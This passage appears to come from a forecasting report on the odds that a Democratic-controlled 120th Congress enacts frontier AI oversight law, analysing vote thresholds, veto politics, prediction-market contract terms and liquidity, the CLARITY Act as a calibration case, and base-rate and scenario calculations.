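Democrats will have 56 senators, including two independents who caucus with them, and Republicans will have 44 (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). In the House, a recount in Minnesota brought Democrats to 260 seats on December 3, against 173 for Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). That is the largest House majority either party has won since Democrats took 267 seats in 1990 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority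 in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262 seats.

The table assumes that every member votes and that Republicans win both runoffs. Each runoff that Democrats win would lower the House override figures by one.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if Democrats are united | Republicans needed if 6 Democratic senators and 26 representatives vote no |
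|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage in the Senate, after cloture | 51 | 56 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 10 |
| Override in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 56 |
| Override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 17 |

The last column shows what happens if about one Democrat in ten defects. Passage remains easy, but for cloture or an override, sponsors need one more Republican for every Democrat they lose. An override is harder in the Senate, where sponsors would need a quarter of Republicans even with Democrats united, compared with about a sixth in the House.

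Absences affect cloture and veto override votes in the Senate differently. Cloture takes three-fifths of all senators, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so if six Republican senators stayed away, the threshold would fall from 67 to 63, and sponsors would need seven Republican votes instead of 11. A Republican who wanted a bill to pass but feared Trump could therefore help by missing the override vote.

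### Does it matter which party is in charge?

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) makes the classic argument that unified party control of government matters less than people assume. Mayhew used journalists' year-end reviews and policy specialists' later judgments to list 267 major laws enacted between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed about 13 of them per two-year term when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and about 12 when control was divided. Prominent investigations were also about equally common under unified and divided control.

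Sarah Binder objected that a count of laws doesn't show how many Congress failed to pass. Passing 12 laws is a better record when there are 15 pressing problems than when there are 40. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues of each period and calculated the share that Congress left unresolved. That share was higher under divided government. It also rose when there were fewer moderates and when the two chambers disagreed. *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (1997), by George Edwards, Andrew Barrett and Jeffrey Peake, similarly found that presidents opposed important bills more often under divided government and that more of those bills failed.

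Binder's measure is more useful for frontier AI, because Congress could pass the dozen major laws Mayhew would expect in 2027 and 2028 without passing any on AI.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains lawmaking without reference to parties. If the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the most AI regulation to the one who wants the least, a bill that increases regulation needs the 60th senator's vote to get past a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, the 67th's. The bill fails if a senator whose vote it needs prefers the existing law, whichever party has the majority.

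On this account, the election mattered because it changed who holds those positions. If every Democrat wants more regulation than every Republican, the 60th senator in the 119th Congress, which began with 47 Democratic senators, was the Republican ranked 13th most favorable to regulation, and in the 120th it will be the fourth. The 67th senator moves from the 20th most favorable Republican to the 11th, and the 290th representative from the 75th to the 30th.

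Actual legislators do not line up this neatly on AI. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants stricter rules than some Democrats do. Krehbiel's basic model also assumes that a bill with enough support gets a vote. That was not true of the House under Speaker Mike Johnson, but this obstacle will disappear in January. At the White House in late September, Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

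The Congress of 2007–2009 is a close precedent, because Democrats had just won both chambers under a Republican president, George W. Bush. Their proposals fared very differently:

- **Fuel economy.** An energy bill that raised standards for new cars, and also taxes on oil companies, fell one vote short of cloture in December 2007. Its sponsors dropped the taxes, the Senate passed it 86 to 8, and Bush signed it. He had called for lower gasoline use himself that January.
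- **The minimum wage.** Democrats attached an increase to a bill that paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Bush signed it in May 2007.
- **Product safety.** After companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint, Congress strengthened the Consumer Product Safety Commission with almost no votes against. Bush signed that law in August 2008.
- **Children's health insurance.** Bush vetoed two bills to expand it, and the House fell 13 votes short of overriding the first veto. President Obama signed an expansion in February 2009, two weeks after taking office.

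Democrats had only 51 senators then, so they start from a stronger position in 2027. But Bush had already accepted the aim of the fuel economy law, whereas Trump has not asked Congress to impose any safety duties on AI developers.

### What a majority controls by itself

Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold, which bills to mark up and whom to subpoena. In October, Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. From January they can compel answers. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants AI executives to testify under oath, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation in September, but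 a subpoena would be harder to refuse.

The resulting evidence could matter later if an accident makes Congress want to act quickly. Sen. Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry had run for more than two years before the thalidomide story gave his bill a chance. But Democrats have many other targets. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a list of planned technology investigations, compiled in late November. The latest entries on the list were all about the chipmaker Nvidia and its dealings with the administration.

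Democrats can also move a bill through committee and the House without any Republican votes. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, could lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass it. This would let Democrats put Republicans on record even if the bill later failed. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that he expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them.

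Democrats' control of must-pass bills matters more. They will write the first drafts of the next defense authorization and of the bills that fund the government after September 30, 2027. An AI provision in one of these bills would still need 60 Senate votes, but Trump could not veto it without vetoing the whole bill. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so this route would probably not produce a law until late 2027.

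The Senate's new majority can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider almost none of them over the two years. Democrats could offer to confirm some in exchange for Trump's signature on a bill. But a standoff could also damage a new law, because the head of a new AI regulator would probably need Senate confirmation.

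Democrats are unlikely to remove the filibuster. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works, challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership and lost on December 1 (ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Binder also doubts Democrats would remove it now, because Trump could veto whatever they passed and a later Republican majority would inherit the weaker rules.

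### The likely chairs and their plans

Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is likely to succeed Ted Cruz as chair. On October 7 she published six principles for frontier AI, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in the testing.

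During the September talks, Cruz chaired the committee and Cantwell criticized the talks without taking part in them. Her promotion to chair removes that obstacle but doesn't guarantee a deal, since she also held out for stronger enforcement in the 2022 privacy bill.

The House referred the July FRONTIER Act to two committees and would probably do the same with a similar bill. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead Energy and Commerce. He promises a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", according to Bracy in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. That is vague, but Pallone recently helped turn the KIDS Act from a party-line bill into one that won the votes of two-thirds of the House, and an AI bill needs the same kind of bargain.

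Lofgren announced the day after the election that she would seek the chair of the Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026)). She wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Her district is in Silicon Valley, and in 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed. She argued that the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and relied on tests that did not yet exist. She may therefore be more cautious about regulating AI than the sponsors of the strictest bills.

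Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans to pursue her bill on independent evaluation and another on companies' liability for harmful actions by their AI systems. The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports a proposal for a special Senate committee on AI, as Democrats debate how to pass rules quickly.

### Which Republicans might join?

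Four Republican senators whose terms run to at least January 2029 have proposed or negotiated binding duties for AI companies: Hawley, Cruz, John Kennedy and John Thune. Their votes would be just enough for cloture, but they have backed different laws. Hawley has backed federal testing, Kennedy a kill switch, and Thune and Cruz a bill that would override state rules.

Binder expects that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. If so, getting from 60 votes to the 67 needed to override a veto may be easier than it seems. It could also be harder, because senators who vote for a bill don't have to vote to override the president. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two minor bills, on a Colorado water pipeline and tribal land in Florida, although both had passed Congress without recorded opposition. Thirty-five House Republicans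 voted to override the pipeline veto. That many would be enough for an override in the next House, but not all 35 will still be members.

Republicans showed some signs after the election of being more willing to oppose Trump. In November, Sen. John Curtis of Utah and several colleagues objected when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump had pressed the company's board. They were concerned about chip smuggling to China, a subject Republicans are more comfortable with than regulating American developers. Wallach thinks coalitions large enough to override a veto are now conceivable, especially on bills that take power back from the president. An AI bill could partly do that, for example by limiting officials' informal power to delay a model.

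At most five House Republicans have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if all five returned in January, overriding a veto would require 25 more Republicans.

### The case that Trump would sign

Hashim argued the morning after the election that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it. In his view, Trump hates losing and may dismiss the advisers who led him into the defeat. Hashim also expected companies that anticipate a Democratic president in 2028 to soften their opposition, and AI's effects to become harder to ignore.

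Trump has changed course on AI before, when his administration began reviewing models before release. A law requiring the audits in the White House accord would add few obligations for the six companies that signed it. Trump also has something to gain from a bill. He has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since 2025, and for the rest of his term he cannot get that without Democratic votes. A White House spokeswoman told Stevenson that Trump was willing to work with Democrats, though she warned against "radical left policies".

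A president can come to accept legislation he has resisted. Clinton vetoed two Republican bills to overhaul welfare in late 1995 and early 1996, then signed a third that August, less than three months before he stood for reelection. Trump can't run again, so he has less reason than Clinton had to give up an unpopular position that his opponents could campaign against.

### The case that he would veto

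Trump's past statements and his preference for voluntary agreements suggest the opposite. Three days after the election, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. On December 3, his administration set deadlines for the accord without proposing a bill.

Signing an AI oversight bill would also mean Trump gave Democrats a victory before a presidential election. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development. Trump could cite that fall as a reason to block any bill that delayed AI releases.

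Hashim's prediction rests mostly on how Trump might react to defeat. Trump has not replaced his AI policy or endorsed a bill in the month since, though that is a short time to judge by. He is therefore more likely to veto a licensing system, or a bill that leaves every state law in place, than to sign it. A bill that turned the accord's audits into law and overrode some state rules would have a much better chance, although many Democrats would dislike it.

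Trump could also let an AI bill become law without signing it if he disliked it but expected to lose an override vote. In July 2026 he said he would not sign a bipartisan housing bill, but he didn't threaten to veto it (ABC News' *Trump says he 'will not sign' bipartisan housing bill* (2026)). According to Law360's *Trump Won't Sign Housing Bill Set To Become Law*, he was protesting Congress's failure to pass voter ID rules, and the bill was due to become law without his signature.

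Congress might still enact AI oversight after a veto. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) found that presidents use vetoes to extract concessions, and that Congress often sends back a bill closer to what the president wants. Democrats could pass a strong bill in the spring of 2027, lose it to a veto and return with a weaker one in the autumn.

### What do Democrats themselves want?

Democrats agree that Congress should do more about AI but disagree about what to do first. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group seeking compromise with Republicans and another wanting sweeping regulation. The election has enlarged both groups, because Democrats won seats in conservative states as well as liberal ones.

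**Testing** has the most support among the members who write AI bills, including Trahan, Cantwell and Sen. Adam Schiff, but they differ over the details. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency, whereas the three comprehensive bills of November and December would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department.

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Sanders is on Schumer's leadership team, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Moderates are wary. Rep. Scott Peters of California called the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". If 20 Democratic senators opposed a ban, it would need 24 Republican votes for cloture, more than half of the Senate's Republicans.

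**Data centers and jobs** are closer to what voters talk about, but none of the measures described here would make a frontier model safer. Schumer said two days after the election that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers would be one of his priorities. Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a single large bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Sens. Mark Warner and Hawley proposed in 2025 that employers report layoffs caused by AI.

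A data center bill could reach the floor first because it is popular and easy to explain. Members could then tell voters they had acted on AI, which would reduce the pressure for an oversight law. Democrats could also put both subjects in one bill to keep both groups of supporters together. But a combined bill would draw opposition from builders and utilities as well as AI companies, and narrow technology bills have usually done better.

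The division also limits how far party leaders can bargain. The Progressive Caucus had more than 90 members in the 119th Congress, and 43 Democratic votes against a bill would stop it in the next House if Republicans also opposed it. If Schumer agreed to override state laws and lost ten Democratic senators as a result, he would need 14 Republicans instead of four. That might still be easier, since many Republicans want a deal that overrides state laws.

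### What the 2028 election could change

The 121st Congress begins on January 3, 2029, and a new president takes office 17 days later. If a Democrat wins and the party keeps both chambers, the veto will no longer be an obstacle. With 56 senators, Democrats would then need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, instead of 11 to override a veto.

Democrats might not need Republican votes, because they could end the filibuster. Binder's main argument against ending it is that Trump could veto the resulting bills, and that argument would no longer apply once he leaves office. Democrats tried to weaken the filibuster for a voting rights bill in January 2022 but failed because two of their own senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, refused. Both have since left the Senate.

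But Democrats cannot count on keeping their seats. In 2028 they will have to defend many House districts that they won in 2026 but that normally vote Republican. The Senate seats on the ballot that year include Sherrod Brown's in Ohio and those of Thune, Kennedy and Rand Paul. A Republican president with a Republican Senate could leave AI policy much as it was in 2026.

The 2028 presidential election will affect bargaining well beforehand. Several Democratic senators may run, and a candidate who needs primary voters has little reason to vote for a compromise that activists call weak. Democrats who expect to win can also wait for a Democratic president, as their party did with children's health insurance after Bush's vetoes. That wait lasted about 16 months, but a bill that Trump vetoed in spring 2027 would wait almost two years.

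## What do prediction markets and experts estimate, and how far can they be trusted?

Few forecasters have given a probability that Congress will pass a frontier AI oversight law. The closest public forecasting questions cover only 2025 and 2026 and attracted little money. Most also leave out disclosure and audits, the duties Congress seems most likely to impose. The best-known forecast for 2027 comes from a journalist, who gave no probability.

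### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a $1 contract on an AI law costs 17 cents, a trader who gives the law a 30 percent chance expects an average payout of 30 cents, and so expects to gain 13 cents by buying. A trader who gives it a 5 percent chance can buy the opposite contract for 83 cents and expect an average payout of 95 cents. Purchases like the first raise the price of the original contract, while purchases like the second lower it. If the price levels off at 17 cents, people read that as a 17 percent chance that the law will pass.

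This reading is only approximate. At a price of 9 cents, $100 buys about 1,100 contracts that pay if the law passes, but only about 110 that pay if it fails. One optimist can therefore balance ten pessimists who each stake the same amount. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), the economist Charles Manski showed that if all traders stake a fixed budget on whichever side looks profitable, a price of *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For a price of 9 cents, the range is about 1 to 17 percent. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that traders who are more cautious with their money usually bring the price close to the average belief.

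Interest also distorts the price of unlikely events. If savings accounts pay 4 percent a year, the exchange pays no interest, and a market has 211 days left, a trader gives up about 2.3 percent in interest by betting. A trader who is certain that no law will pass should therefore pay no more than 97.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if none does. The contract on passage can then stay at about 2 cents even if nobody expects a law to pass.

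### Which forecasts exist?

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money. Metaculus and the forecasting program at RAND, a research organization, instead ask their users for probabilities and combine them.

| Question | Probability | Date | Participation | Deadline and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: AI regulation becomes law | 17% | June 3, 2026 | $7,100 traded | January 1, 2027 |
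| Polymarket: US enacts AI safety bill | 9% | June 3, 2026 | $99,000 traded | December 31, 2026 |
| Metaculus: AI safety statute or executive order | 21% | Summer 2026 | 820 forecasters | End of 2026 |
| RAND: substantive AI legislation | 1% | Close of question | Panel of forecasters | End of 2025, resolved no |

The June prices are older than the Hugging Face attack, the September warnings and the election, so they are not a guide to the odds in December. They come from two pages that copy the exchanges' data, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

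The contract terms in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* require a law that restricts products using large language models in at least one of these ways:

- It forbids their creation.
- It limits how developers train them, for example by restricting data or the number of parameters.
- It prevents certain uses, such as interacting with customers.
- It restricts Americans' use of foreign products, or the sale of American ones to foreigners.

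Polymarket's rule includes the same limits on training and use. It also counts a ban on creating or *releasing* specific systems and a requirement for human oversight of how AI systems operate, but it has no clause on foreign trade.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, was closer to this report's definition of an oversight law. Binding standards for safety or transparency would have counted, but studies, research funding and executive orders would not.

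Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also covered executive orders, which are much easier to achieve than statutes because a president can sign one alone. Its forecasters evidently had orders in mind, because the page listed a "watered down EO" among the reasons for a lower probability. The 21 percent estimate is therefore too high for a statute alone.

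The next table compares how the three rules that cover only statutes would treat different kinds of law. "Unclear" means the wording could support either answer.

| Kind of law | Kalshi | Polymarket | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reports or audits | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Government power to block a release | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| A license for each release | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
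| A required kill switch | Not listed | Probably | Yes |
| A ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ban on companion chatbots for children | Probably | Probably | Probably |

A bet on Kalshi or Polymarket that Congress will pass AI legislation could lose even if Congress requires audits. It could also pay out on a law that keeps children away from chatbots but places no safety duty on frontier developers. A clause in the annual defense bill requiring human control of a military system might also satisfy Polymarket's wording.

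The rules also differ on bills that become law without the president's signature. Polymarket's rules require a bill to be "signed into federal law", which, read literally, excludes bills enacted over a veto and bills the president leaves unsigned. Kalshi relies on the Library of Congress's list of bills that have become law, so both would count. Kalshi's staff decide disputed results. On Polymarket, approved users propose a result, others can challenge it, and holders of a crypto token vote on the challenge.

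Forecasts for 2025 were easy to get right. The RAND panel's final forecast was a 1 percent chance, and Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* shows a similar contract at 1 cent. No qualifying law passed. Robinhood noted that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law on intimate images, did not count, although it mentions AI. Polymarket also had a 2025 question, which expired on December 31, according to Orrery, a site that tracks the exchange.

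### How little money sets the odds

On June 3, Kalshi's price was almost double Polymarket's. The different rules and thin trading may each explain part of that gap. Kalshi's traders had staked only $31 on the question in the previous 24 hours.

Polymarket's AI question had more money behind it, but little of that money was actively traded. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows a 27 percent chance when traders had staked a total of $98,100. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reported 13 percent on May 30, and by June 3 the price was 9 percent and the total staked was $99,400. The odds had therefore fallen by two-thirds on about $1,300 of trading. News may have contributed, since President Trump refused to sign the first version of his executive order on May 21, but one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the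 price as far.

Many political markets are this small. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 87 percent held less than $10,000. The group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1 percent of accounts controlled 68 percent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. A market price can therefore reflect the bets of a few people, though it may still be accurate if the biggest bettors are the best informed. Struct's *Will AI chip export licensing become law this year?* shows an extreme case, a market in which four traders had staked $41.

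### What named experts predicted

In September, Sen. John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that Congress could not pass a broad AI bill before the midterms, and probably could not in the lame-duck session either. Congress passed none before November 3. It had still passed none by December 5, but the lame-duck session lasts until January 3. Predictions that Congress won't act are usually right, so this is only slight evidence of Kennedy's forecasting skill.

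Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, made a riskier forecast on November 4 that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act would pass in early 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought strict liability or data center moratoria might also be possible. He wrote that he "suspects" this will happen and that it is not guaranteed, so it would be hard to count a failure against him. His forecast also requires much more than the passage of some oversight law. If Congress passed a disclosure law in October 2027, he would have been wrong about both the content and the date.

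Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives a reason for caution about such forecasts. It scored predictions by 284 specialists over about two decades and found that they barely beat random guessing. They did not clearly beat simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change, in any field. The experts most sought after by journalists did worse than the others.

### The CLARITY Act as a test

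The CLARITY Act, a bill to settle which agencies regulate which crypto assets, is a better test of market odds than Polymarket's AI question because traders bet almost 50 times as much on it. By early August 2026, they had bet $4.76 million on whether Trump would sign it that year. The bill also had advantages over any frontier AI bill. Trump and much of the crypto industry supported it. In July 2025 the House had approved it by 294 votes to 134, and 78 Democrats were among the supporters. The Senate Banking Committee followed in May 2026, by 15 votes to 9.

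| Date in 2026 | Chance of becoming law in 2026 | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 82% | |
| Start of May | 46% | |
| Days before May 14 | 73% | Committee vote approaching |
| About June | 47%, from 74% a month earlier | Objections over illicit finance and ethics |
| July 21 | 57% | Reported deal on ethics rules |
| July 30 | 27% | |
| Early August | 15.5% (22% on Kalshi) | Senate leader had not scheduled a vote |
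| August 20 | 16% | Trump hosted crypto executives |
| October 10 | 5% | Senate had blocked the bill |

The February and July 30 prices come from Pratt's *The CLARITY Act's Passage Premium*, and the May prices come from BeInCrypto's *Polymarket Odds Flash 73% on Clarity Act Becoming Law in 2026*. Coin Insider's *Polymarket Odds on CLARITY Act Drop to 47% Amid Law Enforcement Standoff* reports the fall that followed. The July 21 figure comes from the newsletter of the crypto exchange Gemini (2026), which did not name the market. The early August prices come from The Defiant's *Traders Push Clarity Act Odds Into 2027 After Thune Skips Cloture Filing*, and the October price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

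The Senate failed to advance the bill on September 15, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The vote was 49 to 50, 11 short of the 60 needed. CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) reports that every Democrat and four Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis, voted no. The main dispute was how far the bill should restrict the Trump family's crypto businesses. Democrats rejected the sponsors' final offer, although the sponsors had accepted more than 120 of their earlier requests.

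By November 14 the bill still had not passed. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thought a Democratic rewrite in the next Congress was more likely than passage before January 3. The 2026 contracts had not formally resolved, but they were almost certain to resolve "no".

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. If the bill fails, the February price scores 0.67, the mid-May price 0.53, the July 30 price 0.07, and the October price almost 0. A constant forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25. Traders therefore did worse than that forecast for parts of the spring, but by late July, almost seven weeks before the vote, they clearly favored the correct outcome.

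One bill isn't enough to show that the February price was wrong, since about one in five events with an 82 percent chance should fail to happen. The jump in May is more suspicious. Traders raised the odds from 46 to 73 percent before a committee vote, although Republicans held only 53 seats and still needed at least seven Democrats on the floor. The committee's approval did not secure those votes. Some traders may also have bet on what they hoped would happen, because users of a crypto-based exchange tend to favor crypto legislation. The odds could jump in a similar way if an AI bill clears committee in 2027, but that jump would deserve less weight unless the bill had also gained support from Republican senators.

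Traders were better at distinguishing a Senate vote from enactment. Pythia's *Trump summoned the crypto executives* (2026) reports that on August 20 they gave a Senate vote a 78 percent chance and a signed law 16 percent. Assuming the bill needed that vote to become law, these prices imply about a 20 percent chance of enactment if the vote took place (0.16 divided by 0.78). The vote took place and the bill failed.

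Professional analysts were no more pessimistic than the traders. In mid-August, TD Cowen's Washington research group gave the Clarity Act a 25 percent chance of passing in the next few months, according to The Block's *What's next for the Clarity Act as September brings a tough road* (2026).

Unlike the AI questions, the crypto contracts also had a series of deadlines. In early August, Kalshi's traders gave a crypto market bill a 22 percent chance of becoming law before January 2027, 43 percent before July 2027 and 65 percent before January 2028. The differences between these prices imply a 21 percent chance of enactment in the first half of 2027 and a 22 percent chance in the second. Most traders evidently expected a delay rather than a permanent defeat, though they did not yet know that Democrats would win Congress. Comparable contracts on frontier AI would be far more informative about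 the 120th Congress than questions with a single deadline in December 2026.

### Research on accuracy, and base rates

Most research on prediction markets concerns elections and sports rather than bills, but one finding applies to any market with a distant deadline. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Estimates?* (2013), Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found that prices were fairly accurate when an event was close, but that further ahead, traders overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones. This bias probably made June's prices of 9 and 17 percent, about seven months before the deadline, somewhat too high. It does not explain the early price for the CLARITY Act, which erred in the other direction.

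*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), by John Nay, provides a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. It covers nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513, or about 3.6 percent, became law. Nay trained a statistical model on earlier Congresses and tested it on later ones. When a bill was new, facts such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted whether it would become law better than its wording did. The wording was the better predictor when the model used the latest version of each bill, and combining the wording with the other facts always gave the best predictions.

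High accuracy can make a model like this look better than it is, because predicting failure for every bill would have been right more than 96 percent of the time. It is more useful to test whether the model ranks the bills that became law above the rest. The model also learns mainly from uncontroversial bills, and its data don't cover whether a president changes his mind about AI.

The 3.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of the chance that Congress enacts frontier AI oversight, because it applies to a single bill and any of many bills could become law. If 50 AI bills each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If they all depended on the same few votes, that chance would stay close to 2 percent. The real situation is between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one, because the same leaders and the same president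 are obstacles to every bill.

Counting bills also misses proposals that pass inside other bills. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson traced such "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) and found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. That count leaves out the AI provisions in the December 2025 defense law.

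It may be better to base an estimate on the number of Congresses than on the number of bills. Members tried to write a frontier law in the 118th Congress and the 119th, and neither had enacted one by December 5. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one failure. With no successes in two attempts, it gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 percent, for the next Congress. This estimate is only a starting point because it does not account for the new majority, the companies' changing positions or Trump's opposition.

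### An illustration: a chain of steps

A forecaster can instead break passage into steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bill in the 120th Congress has a 0.8 chance of passing the House, a 0.5 chance of then winning 60 Senate votes and a 0.5 chance of then getting Trump's signature. The chance that it clears all three steps is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20.

| Step changed, with the others as before | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
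|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 60 senators | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Signature | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

If House passage were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 0.25, whereas certainty of 60 yes votes in the Senate would double it from 0.20 to 0.40. New information about Republican senators or Trump therefore matters more to the estimate than another Democratic sponsor in the House.

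The largest error comes from treating the steps as independent. Republican senators pay attention to Trump's position, so a bill he accepts is more likely to reach 60 votes. Suppose there is an even chance that he is open to a bill. If he is, the Senate chance is 0.8 and the signature chance is 0.9. If he is hostile, they are 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the forecast rises by half, from 0.20 to 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.30.

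Dependence can also lower the result. A strict bill might please House Democrats and repel Republican senators. If strict and moderate bills are equally likely, and a strict bill has a 0.95 chance in the House and 0.2 in the Senate while a moderate one has 0.65 and 0.8, the averages are again 0.8 for the House and 0.5 for the Senate. But the chance of passing both chambers falls from 0.40 to about 0.36, and the overall chance falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

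The chain leaves out other routes to a law. If Congress had a one-in-ten chance of overriding a veto, the total would rise from 0.20 to 0.22. Sponsors could also try again after a veto or add their text to the defense bill. A forecaster can also make almost any law look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps with a 0.9 chance each multiply to 0.35, and people who list many steps often forget that success at one makes the next more likely.

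### An illustration: with and without a major incident

Another method averages over two possible futures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a major AI incident has a 0.3 chance of happening during the 120th Congress, and that the chance of an oversight law is 0.6 if the incident happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall chance of a law is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Lowering the chance of an incident to 0.1 gives a total of 0.24, and raising it to 0.5 gives 0.40. The chance of a law without an incident matters a great deal because there will probably be no incident. Raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the total to 0.39, slightly more than if the chance of a law after an incident rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

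The 0.6 is the hardest number to defend. Five of the nine historical disasters compared earlier led to a major law, but this is weak support, since several of those disasters are remembered mainly because a law followed. The same figure also applies to every incident, whatever its kind or date, though one in November 2028 would leave Congress only weeks to act.

Rapid progress in AI could make an incident more likely and also alarm legislators before one happened. The chance of a law without an incident would then depend on how dangerous the models had become.

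The same calculation shows why laws so often seem to follow disasters. The future with an incident accounts for 0.18 of the 0.32 total, so if Congress did pass a law, there would be a 56 percent chance (0.18 divided by 0.32) that an incident had come first, even though an incident had only a 30 percent chance of happening.
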